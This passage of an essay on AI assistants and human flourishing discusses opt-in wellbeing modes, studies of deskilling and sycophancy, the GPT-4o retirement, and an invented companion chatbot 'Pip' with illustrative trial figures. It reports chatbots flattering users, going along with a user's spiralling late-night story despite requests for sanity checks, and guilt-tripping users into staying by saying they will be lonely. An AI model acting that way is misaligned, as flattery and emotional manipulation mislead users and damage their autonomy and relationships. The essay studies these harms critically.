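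If Mina and her friends have quarrelled, the assistant can decline to write a message ending the friendships that night and help her say that she is upset. She can still end them herself the next morning, so the decision is still hers. For the reason Nussbaum gives, the assistant needs much less evidence to refuse Mina than it would to refuse an adult. Children learn to make and keep friends by doing it, so Mina's friendships now affect what she will be able to choose later. If the friends are bullying her, keeping away from them may be sensible, and the assistant should help her do that and encourage her to tell an adult she trusts.

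If an adult is isolating Mina, the assistant may have to alert someone, even if she asks it not to. The company should decide in advance whom to alert, and tell children in plain language when they sign up. That person can't always be a parent, because a parent may be the person Mina is afraid of. Even then, the assistant should not pretend to be Mina and write something friendly to her classmates.

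All this assumes the assistant knows how old people are. If it guesses from their writing, it will treat some adults as children and question them about their friendships. If it asks for proof of age, it will collect identity documents from people who only wanted help with a message.

### A wellbeing mode that people choose

Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in wellbeing mode that would let people decide in advance how much of this they want. Providers would keep optimising for immediate preferences in tasks such as coding and summarising. The mode would apply to conversations about relationships, habits and hard decisions, where the most helpful answer is often not the one people want to hear.

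People would also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, who does what they ask, a collaborator, who thinks the matter through with them, or a coach, who challenges them. As a concierge, the assistant would simply write Greta's message. As a collaborator, it might ask what she wants her friends to understand, and as a coach, it might remind her that in January she said she wanted to see more of them. When it disagreed with her, it would briefly explain why, citing evidence or her own goals. She could override it, change the goal or switch the assistant's role.

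The assistant would start with a nudge, move to a challenge, and suggest outside help when more is at stake. It would also watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep, or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It might respond by slowing the conversation down, saying what it had noticed, and asking whether the person would like a different mode. Most of this falls under the first four actions in the table.

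Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism with user choice, reversibility and transparency. They concede that an opt-in design does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and the way the choice appears on the screen can still steer people, and they want auditors to check these too. For example, the role name "coach" may sound more admirable than "concierge".

Relying on people's own goals protects them from a moralising assistant, but it limits what a coach can do. If Greta told the coach that her goal was to waste less energy on people, it could not appeal to her stated goals to question her when she asked for the message. It might even challenge her for accepting an invitation. The proposal suits people who want to change but keep putting it off better than people whose goals have changed.

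### Flourishing as users and communities define it

*Positive Alignment*, whose contributors include researchers at universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that most alignment research concentrates on preventing harm, and that a model could meet every safety constraint without doing people much good. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems that stay safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing, as users and communities define it.

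They compare such a system to a lawyer or a doctor. Clients want an expert's judgement as well as someone to carry out instructions, but they keep the final decision. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them act on their deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. Some people could choose a system that simply follows instructions, and others one that helps them develop or keep to their ethical commitments.

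They also don't want one company or institution to decide what flourishing is. They propose that developers build general models that countries, organisations and communities can adapt, and that many legitimate bodies oversee them. They discuss, for example, drawing up a model's principles through public deliberation and revising them as people's views change.

Laukkonen and colleagues would draw on theories based on pleasure, desire, objective goods and virtue, rather than choosing one. These theories lead to different conclusions about Greta, who feels fine and has what she wants but lacks friends. Somebody has to decide how much each consideration matters, and the researchers would presumably leave that to her.

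It is less clear what should happen when a user and her community disagree. Suppose a village adapts an assistant to local values and decides that it should not teach girls algebra, and a girl asks for a lesson. Whether the assistant should teach her depends on whether she or the village defines flourishing. Nussbaum would side with the girl, and the village should at least not be able to prevent her from using another assistant. A community may still reasonably set some limits, for example by switching the assistant off in its own place of worship.

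Laukkonen and colleagues list questions that researchers have neglected, including who specifies the values and how users can meaningfully consent or opt in. The question of consent is especially difficult when an AI system has already influenced the person consenting.

### When AI has influenced the decision to opt in

Suppose the company offers Greta the wellbeing mode after eight months and she declines because she doesn't want an app to lecture her about friends. The chatbot may be part of why she feels that way. Or suppose she accepts because the chatbot recommended it in the warm tone she has come to trust. Either way, the company can't use her answer to show that her wants are free of its influence. Asking about her deeper goals doesn't help if the chatbot has changed those too.

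The company could ask people before their first conversation, when this chatbot could not yet have influenced their answers, though others they had used might have. But new users know little about what they are choosing, and holding them to an early answer would put their past preferences above their present ones. As a compromise, the company could start with the early answer and let people change it whenever they like, perhaps after reminding them what they first said. Someone who expects to be tempted could choose a stricter rule, such as a week's wait before she can turn the mode off.

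The company could also measure how much its product influences the choice by randomly assigning 2,000 new users, half to get the offer at sign-up and half after three months, including people who had stopped using the app by then. If 40% of the first group opted in and only 25% of the second, the difference would be much too large to be chance, and would show that three months of experience made people less willing to opt in. The influence might not be bad, since some people may have learned that they didn't need the mode. To help judge this, the company could ask people for their reasons, using a human interviewer or a plain form rather than the chatbot.

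Opting in therefore doesn't solve the problem of AI-shaped desire, but it still matters as a form of consent. If Greta asks a coach to challenge her, it does her no wrong by doing so. The company should also respect her refusal if she declines, even if it suspects that its own product influenced her.

For the same reason, a company should not make basic protections opt-in. The chatbot must not lie to Greta or make her feel guilty for logging off, whichever mode she uses. If people had to opt in to these protections, those whose wants the chatbot had influenced most might be the least likely to do so.

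### The costs of interfering and of deferring

Interfering with people for their own good has at least four costs.

A company that uses the same model for a million people may misjudge everyone in similar circumstances in the same way, whereas an overprotective parent misjudges one child. These people may also come from groups whose word others already discount.

Anderson and colleagues warn that heavy-handed guidance may make people engage less, citing psychological research on reactance, the tendency to resist pressure. They also note that users complained when assistants were too flattering and again when the assistants became cold. If Greta resents a chatbot that nags her about friends, she can switch to one that never mentions them.

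**Loss of practice in choosing.** Koralus reports that the endowment effect, in which people value something more because they own it, weakens with trading experience, and uses this to argue that the way a choice is presented does not always affect the outcome. The finding also suggests that practice can protect people from some forms of influence. A system that makes Ivo's decisions for him may therefore leave him easier to steer, whether or not he wants to rely on it.

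Whoever sets the default for the wellbeing mode decides for every user who keeps whatever setting they find. Suppose 20% of 100,000 users definitely want the mode, 20% definitely don't, and the other 60,000 people keep the default. Then 20,000 people will use the mode if it is off by default, and 80,000 will if it is on. The company could make everyone choose before they continue, but at one minute each this would take about 1,670 hours in total, and the wording of the question might still influence those with no firm view.

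The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that nudges are inevitable because choices always have some structure. Koralus replies that wording makes little difference to many choices, and that a structure that arose by accident differs from one that a team designed to get a result. Koralus also notes that an analysis by Maier and colleagues found no evidence that nudging works after adjusting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. If that is right, 60,000 may be much too high. The company can test this by randomising the default for a small group.

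Deference can also do harm, and the harm can build up slowly. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer the first time, but if the assistant repeats it for weeks, the user may take longer to admit to herself that the other person isn't interested. In a more serious case they cite from press reports, a speculative late-night chat grew into days of continuous use in which the user slept and ate less. When the user asked for sanity checks, the chatbot continued the story. Because the user had asked for an independent judgement, the chatbot could have given one without being paternalistic.

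Greta's case is harder because she isn't asking for a second opinion. Suppose her companion chatbot has told her for months that other people are draining, and she now asks it to write the message to her friends. If the chatbot simply complies, the company can't claim to be neutral, because its own product encouraged the desire behind the request. That influence makes her request weaker evidence of what is good for her.

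But it doesn't follow that the company may decide for her. It has already influenced her judgement, possibly for profit, and overriding her would give it more control over her life. It owes her a correction instead. It should stop the chatbot from disparaging other people, tell her what the chatbot had been saying and how this may have affected her, and offer her a conversation with someone who doesn't work for the company. If she still wants the message after that, the chatbot should write it.

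## When people prefer to depend on AI

Greta's chatbot had been telling her that other people are draining, so the company had something to correct. Ivo is a harder case. Suppose his writing assistant has never flattered or misled him. He began by letting it draft his reports for the housing charity. Now he also asks it which tenants' complaints to take up, whether to apply for a promotion, and whether to forgive his brother over an old debt. He does what it suggests, and his life is going reasonably well. He is a competent adult, he knows he is getting worse at making his own decisions, and he says he would rather have the time it saves him. This is preferred dependence, meaning reliance on an AI system that the person wants to continue even if it weakens their ability to manage without it.

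### Skills, capabilities and delegation

Ivo may have lost a skill, lost a capability, or only delegated some tasks. A person loses a skill when she can no longer do something unaided, but she keeps the capability as long as she has another way to achieve the same thing. She delegates when she has somebody or something else do the work. Each can happen without the others. A surgeon who pays an accountant has delegated the work but can still do arithmetic, and a driver who reads maps well may keep that skill but lose the capability to find an address if the council takes down the street signs.

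Suppose Jayamma could not do arithmetic and used a calculator to check her wages. If the calculator is accurate and affordable, and she can replace it at any shop, she can check her wages as well as anyone. But if the only calculator belongs to the owner of the brick kiln, he can take it away or tamper with it, so her capability is insecure at best. Even with a good calculator, she needs some sense of what the answer should look like, or she will not notice that she typed 400 instead of 40.

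Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Who's in Charge?* that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge it by their own values, or to act on those values. For example, they do not think someone who has forgotten how to steer by the stars is any less empowered if she has satellite navigation.

Ivo's judgement is harder to replace than arithmetic, because whether the assistant can replace it depends on which functioning we mean. The assistant may do better than Ivo if the functioning is having sensible decisions made about his life, but if it is deciding how to live, no tool can do it for him, just as nobody can have a friendship on his behalf.

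### Why practical reason has a special place

Nussbaum takes the second view. Practical reason is one of her ten capabilities, but she thinks that it and affiliation organise the others. A person who can plan her life and reflect on her plans can decide how much work, play and company to have. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum says that people who are well nourished but have no say over their own health and food are being looked after like infants, and that this falls short of what human dignity requires.

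However, she would not stop a monk from vowing obedience, although he gives up many of his own decisions, and Ivo could claim the same freedom. But practical reason may be one of the capabilities that people keep only by using them. If so, by choosing not to use it for ten years, Ivo is also choosing to lose it, even if he doesn't mean to.

Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit help explain why this loss could matter more than others. In *Disadvantage* (2007), they call a disadvantage corrosive if it tends to bring on further disadvantages, and a functioning fertile if it tends to secure other functionings. A poor sense of direction is rarely corrosive, since people who get lost can usually ask the way, but poor judgement could be. If Ivo can't tell good advice from bad, he is more likely to lose money, friends or his health, and less likely to see why.

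This hypothesis about Ivo could be wrong. He may become very bad at ranking housing complaints but remain sensible about his brother. We would need to know whether relying on AI weakens people's abilities at all and, if so, whether the weakness spreads from one task to another.

### What happens when the help stops

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. A control group worked on all the problems without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The table shows how both groups did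 on the last three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the chatbot helped weak participants avoid exclusion. The second experiment based exclusion on an unaided test at the start, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6.

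In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Another 27% had mainly asked for hints or explanations, and they solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated, although the groups had similar scores at the start.

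These experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour, and participants did the final problems straight after losing access to the chatbot, so the results can't show whether a year of such help does lasting damage or whether the effect is gone by the next morning. The control group had also just practised on fraction problems that many of the others had let the chatbot do, so the gap may reflect missed practice more than lost skill.

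Missed practice is a serious problem at school. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 as a maths tutor. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had instructions designed to protect learning. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students did 48% better during practice with the ordinary chatbot and 127% better with the version designed to protect learning. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had either version.

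Bastani and colleagues designed a tutor that almost eliminated this harm. Their study is the best evidence here that guided use can preserve learning, because the researchers chose which students got which version. But students who used this tutor did far better in practice with no matching gain once they were on their own, so a school that judged it by practice scores would have greatly overrated it. Students may make the same mistake. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

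Experienced doctors are a better comparison for Ivo than students are, because he could already write well before he had an assistant. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

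This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. For example, the later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people. The decline remained, however, after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before that period and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but after it was removed their results did not differ significantly from those at the start.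 This trial was not randomised either, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a decline like the Polish one.

The evidence that AI help can stop people from learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it takes away skills they have already mastered. None of these studies tested whether people become worse at running their own lives.

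### Approval is a poor guide

The nearest evidence on that question comes from Sharma and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto. They used Claude models to rate about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025, looking for conversations that could distort what people believe, value or do. For example, a user might ask for the exact wording of every message to a girlfriend and send each one unchanged. In the most extreme cases of reliance, people asked whether to shower or eat first.

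Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The models' ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

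These figures mostly measure what could go wrong, since a single conversation rarely shows what a person values or does next. Clear signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018% of conversations. Some people had sent a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it because it didn't sound like them. The researchers found no clear case that week of someone adopting a moral judgement that was not their own, but people may not notice this or come back to report it.

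Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which people had acted against their values were rated well below average, but this is partly true by definition, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify them.

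People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the raters would have scored a less directive answer. Even so, a company can't treat Ivo's approval as evidence that his dependence is harmless, because his approval would look much the same if the dependence were harming him.

Flattery makes this worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Participants in the experiments also trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more inclined to use that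 model again.

The paper's title overstates its evidence on dependence, because wanting to use a chatbot again after one exchange is much weaker than needing it. But the result on trust applies directly to Ivo. If bad advice can make people more confident in themselves and in the adviser, he can't use his own confidence to judge whether the advice is good. In another of the paper's experiments, people who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected.

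Liu and colleagues suggest another way dependence might strengthen the wish for it. When a chatbot finishes a task in seconds, people may come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels harder. They then ask for help sooner and come to expect tasks to take even less effort. People who never work alone also don't find out what they can do. The experiments did not test these explanations, but if they are right, Ivo may have come to believe that writing was always a chore because he used the assistant, even though it said nothing about writing.

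### The case for depending on others

Many feminist philosophers reject the ideal of self-sufficiency that would have Ivo learn to manage on his own. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, argues that people develop and exercise autonomy through their relationships with others. Eva Feder Kittay, who has written about caring for her severely disabled daughter, points out that everyone begins life dependent and most people will be dependent again. A man who prides himself on needing nobody has usually stopped noticing the work others do for him, such as cooking his meals.

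On this view, we should ask what kind of dependence Ivo has, since he was never independent. Before he had the assistant, he asked his wife about promotions and a colleague about difficult tenants. Sharma and colleagues also do not regard deference as disempowering in itself. They give the example of a doctor, who has great power over a patient but may use it in the patient's interests.

Relational accounts do not justify every dependence that people want. Marina Oshana argues that someone who has chosen to be a slave and is content is not autonomous, because somebody else controls how he lives. Andrea Westlund's test is less strict. She thinks people who defer to a husband or wife in nearly everything can still be autonomous if they are prepared to answer for it when others challenge them. Ivo's wife might ask why he let a chatbot decide about his brother. On Westlund's account, his deference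 would be his own if he could explain that he is too angry to be fair and has found its advice balanced. It would not be his own if he could only say that the chatbot told him to.

Unlike an assistant, a wife or a colleague asks Ivo for advice in return, which gives him practice. They may also tell him that they are tired of making his decisions, and they can talk to his brother. The company that makes the assistant can replace it overnight with a model that gives different advice.

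### Four questions about dependence

Jayamma's calculator, the experiments and Westlund's account suggest four questions to ask about any dependence on an AI system:

1. **Can the person notice errors?** She may rely on somebody else to find them, provided that the other person doesn't rely on the same system.
2. **Can she leave?** She needs another way to get the task done, at a price she can pay, that would not fail at the same moment.
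3. **Could she recover the ability?** It should be possible to learn or relearn it in the time she would have.
4. **Can she revise the decision to delegate?** She must still be able to consider whether the arrangement suits her, using judgement that she has not handed over.

A good answer to either the second or third question can partly make up for a bad answer to the other. Nobody needs to relearn long division while calculators are easy to buy, but if only one company offered a tool, it would matter a great deal whether people could manage without it. Nothing can make up for a bad answer to the fourth question, because a person who can't reconsider will not act on what she learns from the other three. This supports the special place Nussbaum gives practical reason on her list.

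The answers are matters of degree, and they need to be better when the stakes are higher. They are also fairly easy to check. With Ivo's agreement, his manager could plant mistakes in three of the assistant's next ten recommendations and see how many Ivo catches. Ivo could also write down his own decision before he reads the assistant's, and decide a few cases alone each month.

Some people can't pass, and it would be cruel to hold this against them. Edith may never recover the memory she needs to plan her own shopping. Depending on a meal planner may still be her best option, but somebody else must check for errors and keep an alternative ready, with her wishes in mind. In her case, the questions are useful for identifying the safeguards she needs, but not for deciding whether she may have help.

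### Navigation, medicine and morals

| | Navigation | Medical advice | Moral advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice errors | Usually, on arrival | Rarely without an expert | Often not, because nothing settles the matter |
| Leave | Yes, unless every app fails together | Yes, if an independent doctor is available | Yes, but another assistant may share the same bias |
| Recover the ability | Probably, with practice | Patients never had it, and doctors may be losing it | Probably, but it takes real decisions |
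| Revise the decision | Yes | Yes, if the patient still decides what treatment is for | In doubt, because it uses the same judgement |

Ivo drives to tenants' homes using his phone for directions, and he could no longer find most of them without it. This dependence is acceptable. He soon knows if he has reached the wrong street, although he may never notice that the phone took him on a longer route. He can switch to another app, buy a map or ask a passer-by. He doesn't need a sense of direction to decide whether to use the phone. The standard should be stricter for an ambulance driver, because all the apps may depend on the same satellites and she can't stop to ask the way.

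For medical advice, Ivo would fail the first question by himself, as would nearly everyone who sees a doctor. Patients rely on training, licensing and second opinions to catch mistakes. If he asks an assistant whether to change his blood pressure tablets, he needs a doctor or pharmacist who can check the answer. A second opinion is much less useful if the doctor consults the same model.

The Polish study also suggests that the people who check may be losing their own skills without knowing it. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor's results, a hospital would need about 820 examinations from before the change and another 820 from after. No doctor could notice such a decline from memory. Hospitals therefore have to pool results across many doctors and keep some examinations free of AI, even if every doctor would rather use it. The doctors' preferences also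 can't settle the matter because the patients bear the risk.

Ivo should keep part of the treatment decision for himself. An expert, or perhaps an assistant, can tell him how much a drug lowers the risk of a stroke and how tired it may make him. But how much tiredness he is willing to put up with depends on what he wants to do with his days.

Moral advice does worst. If the assistant wrongly tells Ivo to cut off his brother, he may never find out, because he will not see the friendship they would have had. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that he may even feel surer of himself. Switching assistants may not help much, because the 11 models took the writer's side an average of 51% of the time on posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Companies have since replaced many of these models, and newer ones may do better.

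The fourth question is the most troubling. To decide whether he should let a system settle moral questions, Ivo has to judge what sort of person he wants to be and what he owes his brother, which is the kind of judgement he has been handing over. He can decide whether to rely on satellite navigation without using the skill it replaces.

A defender of moral deference can reply that some people judge badly and know it. A man with a violent temper may do well to ask a calmer friend before he acts, and many religious people trust a teacher on moral questions for carefully considered reasons. The philosopher Alison Hills answers that we should want to do what is right and also understand why it is right, and that we can't usually get this understanding just by taking somebody's word. On her view, Ivo can ask for advice, but he has a reason to ask for explanations too, and to work out for himself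 whether they apply.

The verdict could therefore depend on how he uses the assistant. If he only asks whether to forgive his brother and follows the answer, he is likely to fail the first and fourth questions. If he first says what he thinks, asks how his brother might see the debt, and then makes up his own mind, he could pass both and still save himself a sleepless night. The hints in the fractions experiment and the tutor in the Turkish school give some reason to hope that this sort of help preserves judgement too, but neither study looked at decisions about forgiveness.

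Ivo may try this for a week and find it tiresome. If he still wants a straight answer about his brother, the assistant should give him one and explain its reasons, since he might otherwise take the question to a chatbot that flatters him.

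## A companion chatbot assessed step by step

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Some users had grown attached to the model, known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, with fifteen days' notice. Business and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

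### What the protests showed

OpenAI says it restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its warmth and conversational style. Someone who loses her usual tool halfway through writing a novel has a good complaint, whether or not she is attached to the model. A preference for warmth is harder to interpret, because it may be an ordinary preference for a better product or a desire that months of conversation with GPT-4o strengthened.

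The strength of the protests can't settle this, because people get upset about losing cigarettes as well as about losing a good friend. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Giving her one serves her first-order agency, meaning her ability to get what she wants at the moment, but not her second-order agency, which concerns what she wants to want. To find out which protesters were like the smoker, OpenAI would have had to ask them whether they were glad that they wanted GPT-4o, and then see how they got on without it.

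OpenAI also justified the retirement by saying only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, including free users who could not choose GPT-4o, the share was higher among people who could. On a service with 500 million users, 0.1% would still be 500,000 people. The figure shows that most people had moved on, but it is little help in judging how much the others would lose.

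The protests were good evidence that OpenAI should have given people notice in August. Knox and colleagues list "vulnerability to product sunsetting" among the potentially harmful traits of AI companions. A sudden withdrawal can hurt people even if they would be better off without the product in the long run. But a company needs different evidence to judge whether a companion is good for its users.

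### An invented service

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot called Pip for 10,000 adults, 800 of whom are housebound because of illness or disability. All the figures for Pip are illustrative.

Pip is warm and remembers earlier conversations. When users say they can't get out, it suggests online groups and helps them arrange calls and visits. It also messages users first, tells them that nobody else understands them as well as it does, and says it will be lonely when they log off or cancel. The company has built a revised version that is just as warm but doesn't do these last three things.

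To compare the versions, the company recruited 3,300 new applicants, including 300 housebound people. It randomly assigned them to ordinary Pip, revised Pip or a six-month waiting list. In each group, 920 of the people who could go out and 80 of the housebound people answered the final survey. The company counted people as below its friendship threshold if they could not name anyone who would meet or call them within a week of being asked.

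| After six months | Waiting list | Ordinary Pip | Revised Pip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People who can go out** | | | |
| Satisfaction with Pip (0 to 10) | – | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| Satisfaction with life (0 to 10) | 6.8 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Hours a week with Pip | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| Desire to see friends (0 to 10) | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Hours a week with other people | 9.0 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Below the friendship threshold | 12% | 16% | 12.5% |
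| **Housebound people** | | | |
| Desire to see friends (0 to 10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Hours a week with other people, including calls | 3.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Below the friendship threshold | 60% | 45% | 46% |

The company also tested how easy it is to leave. When 1,000 existing users began to cancel, it told a randomly chosen half that Pip would be lonely. Of those told this, 38% stayed, compared with 22% of the others. A month later, half of the people who had stayed after being told this wished they had left, compared with a fifth of those who had stayed without being told.

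### Whether Pip changed what people want

Among people who can go out, ordinary Pip lowered the desire to see friends by 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 0.6. The survey question doesn't mention Pip, so the result can't simply reflect a liking for the product, a problem in some of the real trials. With revised Pip, the difference from the waiting list was only 0.1, which could easily be chance. Both versions are equally warm, so Pip's warmth is probably not the cause. After a two-week break from the app, the gap for ordinary Pip had shrunk to 0.2, so some of the change may last.

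Both versions increased housebound people's desire to see friends by 0.7 points. These people had probably stopped hoping for company they couldn't have, and began to want it again once they had a way to get it.

So Pip influenced both groups, in opposite directions. The company would have to talk to people to judge whether anyone's preference was adaptive in Khader's sense, but it doesn't need to do that before deciding how Pip should behave.

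### Judging the change

The company should first ask what people have lost or gained the ability to do, and then use the waiting list to work out how much of the change Pip caused.

A waiting list is one fair comparison, and a better-designed companion is another. Knox and colleagues count people as harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the AI companion, or with one that its makers had designed more responsibly. Housebound people do better with ordinary Pip than with nothing, and a company that made only that comparison could use it to defend everything Pip does. But they do about as well with revised Pip, so the messages about loneliness do not help them.

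People who can go out spend 1.5 fewer hours a week with others if they use ordinary Pip, but some of them may simply prefer that. The company has more reason to worry about the rise from 12% to 16% in the share below the threshold, because people below it have nobody to turn to even if they want company. Perhaps their friends stopped calling after too many refusals. If Pip has the same effect on all 9,200 users who can go out, it has put about 370 of them below the threshold.

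In the housebound group, the share below the threshold falls from 60% to 45%, or about 120 of 800 people. Subtracting this gain from the other group's loss would give a net loss of 250 people, but Nussbaum would object that the gains of housebound people do nothing for the people who lost their friends. The company doesn't have to trade one group against the other. On these figures, revised Pip would put only about 46 people below the threshold, a number that can't be distinguished from zero, and would still lift about 110 housebound people above it.

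### How far to trust the figures

The estimate of 370 is rough. The 95% interval for the increase is about 1 to 7 percentage points, so the true number could be from about 80 to 660. The two versions differ by 3.5 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 6.7. This is enough to prefer the revised version, which costs little, but it would be weak grounds for closing the service.

The housebound group is small, so its results are imprecise. Its members gained 1.6 hours a week with other people, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.8, so some benefit is likely. The share below the threshold also fell, but the interval runs from a 30-point fall to a slight rise, so that result could be chance. A second trial with 400 housebound people in each group would cut the margin of error on this second result from 15 points to about 7.

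People who didn't answer the final survey might also have distorted the results. Of the people who could go out and had ordinary Pip, 8% dropped out. If those who dropped out of the waiting list were typical, those who dropped out of the Pip group would have to average about 26 hours a week with others to close the gap of 1.5 hours, which is hard to believe.

Two other problems are harder to rule out. Some people on the waiting list probably used a rival chatbot, which would make Pip's effects look smaller than they are. And people who agree to wait six months for a companion may be less lonely than those who wouldn't, so the results may not apply to Pip's most attached users.

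### What the company should do

The company should keep Pip running and move everyone to the revised version. It should stop the messages about loneliness at once, because they work by making people feel guilty and many of those who stay regret it. It should also stop Pip from saying that nobody else understands the user, a claim it has no basis for. Adults who like Pip to message them first can turn that feature on.

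These steps don't override anyone's choice, because the company is changing its own conduct. The company should not limit adults' hours or make Pip cold to drive them away. It should tell all users what the trial found, in plain words and outside the chat. If someone seems to have nobody left to call, Pip may ask whether they would like help with that, and should accept it if they say no. This approach uses only the mildest of the ranked actions an AI system might take when it doubts a request.

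Users rate the revised version lower, so some will protest. The company should learn from GPT-4o and give them perhaps two months' notice, with a chance to try the new version first. If they say it has lost something they valued, such as a sense of humour, the company should try to restore it.

Housebound users need more protection in case Pip later shuts down. They do worst on the part of the test for acceptable dependence that asks whether a person could leave and still meet the same need. The company can improve this by making sure the groups Pip suggests meet on some other service, so that people would keep their new friends if Pip shut down.

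Several findings would change the decision:

- If a larger trial found that revised Pip also puts people below the threshold, the company should look for the cause and stop accepting new users who can go out until it finds one.
- If a repeat of the trial found that ordinary Pip puts nobody below the threshold, the company could let Pip message people first by default. It should still not make them feel guilty for leaving.
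- If the gain for housebound people disappeared in the second trial, the company could no longer defend Pip on the grounds that it brings them human company, though they might still have reason to enjoy it.
- If interviews showed that most people below the threshold had recently moved house and expected to make friends soon, the threshold would be measuring the wrong thing.

### How the other standards would decide

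A company can't use preference satisfaction to choose between the two versions of Pip until somebody decides which preferences count. If it counted only users' present preferences, it would keep most of ordinary Pip, since users rate it higher. But suppose 70% of applicants said before they started that they would regret caring less about their friends. By those earlier preferences, the company should choose the revised version.

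A company that used the waiting list as a natural-shift baseline would reject ordinary Pip for people who can go out, because ordinary Pip moves their desires away from the baseline. It would accept revised Pip for them. However, both versions make housebound people want more company, which moves them further from the baseline, so the company would have to treat Pip's most useful effect as suspect. The distance formula would have the same problem.

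| Decision | Present preferences | Natural-shift baseline | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that Pip will be lonely when people leave | No, because many who stay regret it | No objection unless it changes what they want | No, because it makes leaving harder |
| Keep the other two features that the revised version drops | Yes, because users rate ordinary Pip higher | No, because desire for friends falls | Not by default, because more people end up with nobody to call |
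| Help housebound people find company | Yes | Suspect, because they want more company than before | Yes |
| Close Pip altogether | No | No, if the revised version is available | No |

Under all three standards, some version of Pip would stay available, and the company would have no reason to tell people that Pip will be lonely. The standards differ most on the housebound users, for whom the baseline gives the least plausible result.

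### What China requires

China's rules on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates the official text of all 32 articles into Japanese. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and study tools are exempt if they don't provide such interaction.

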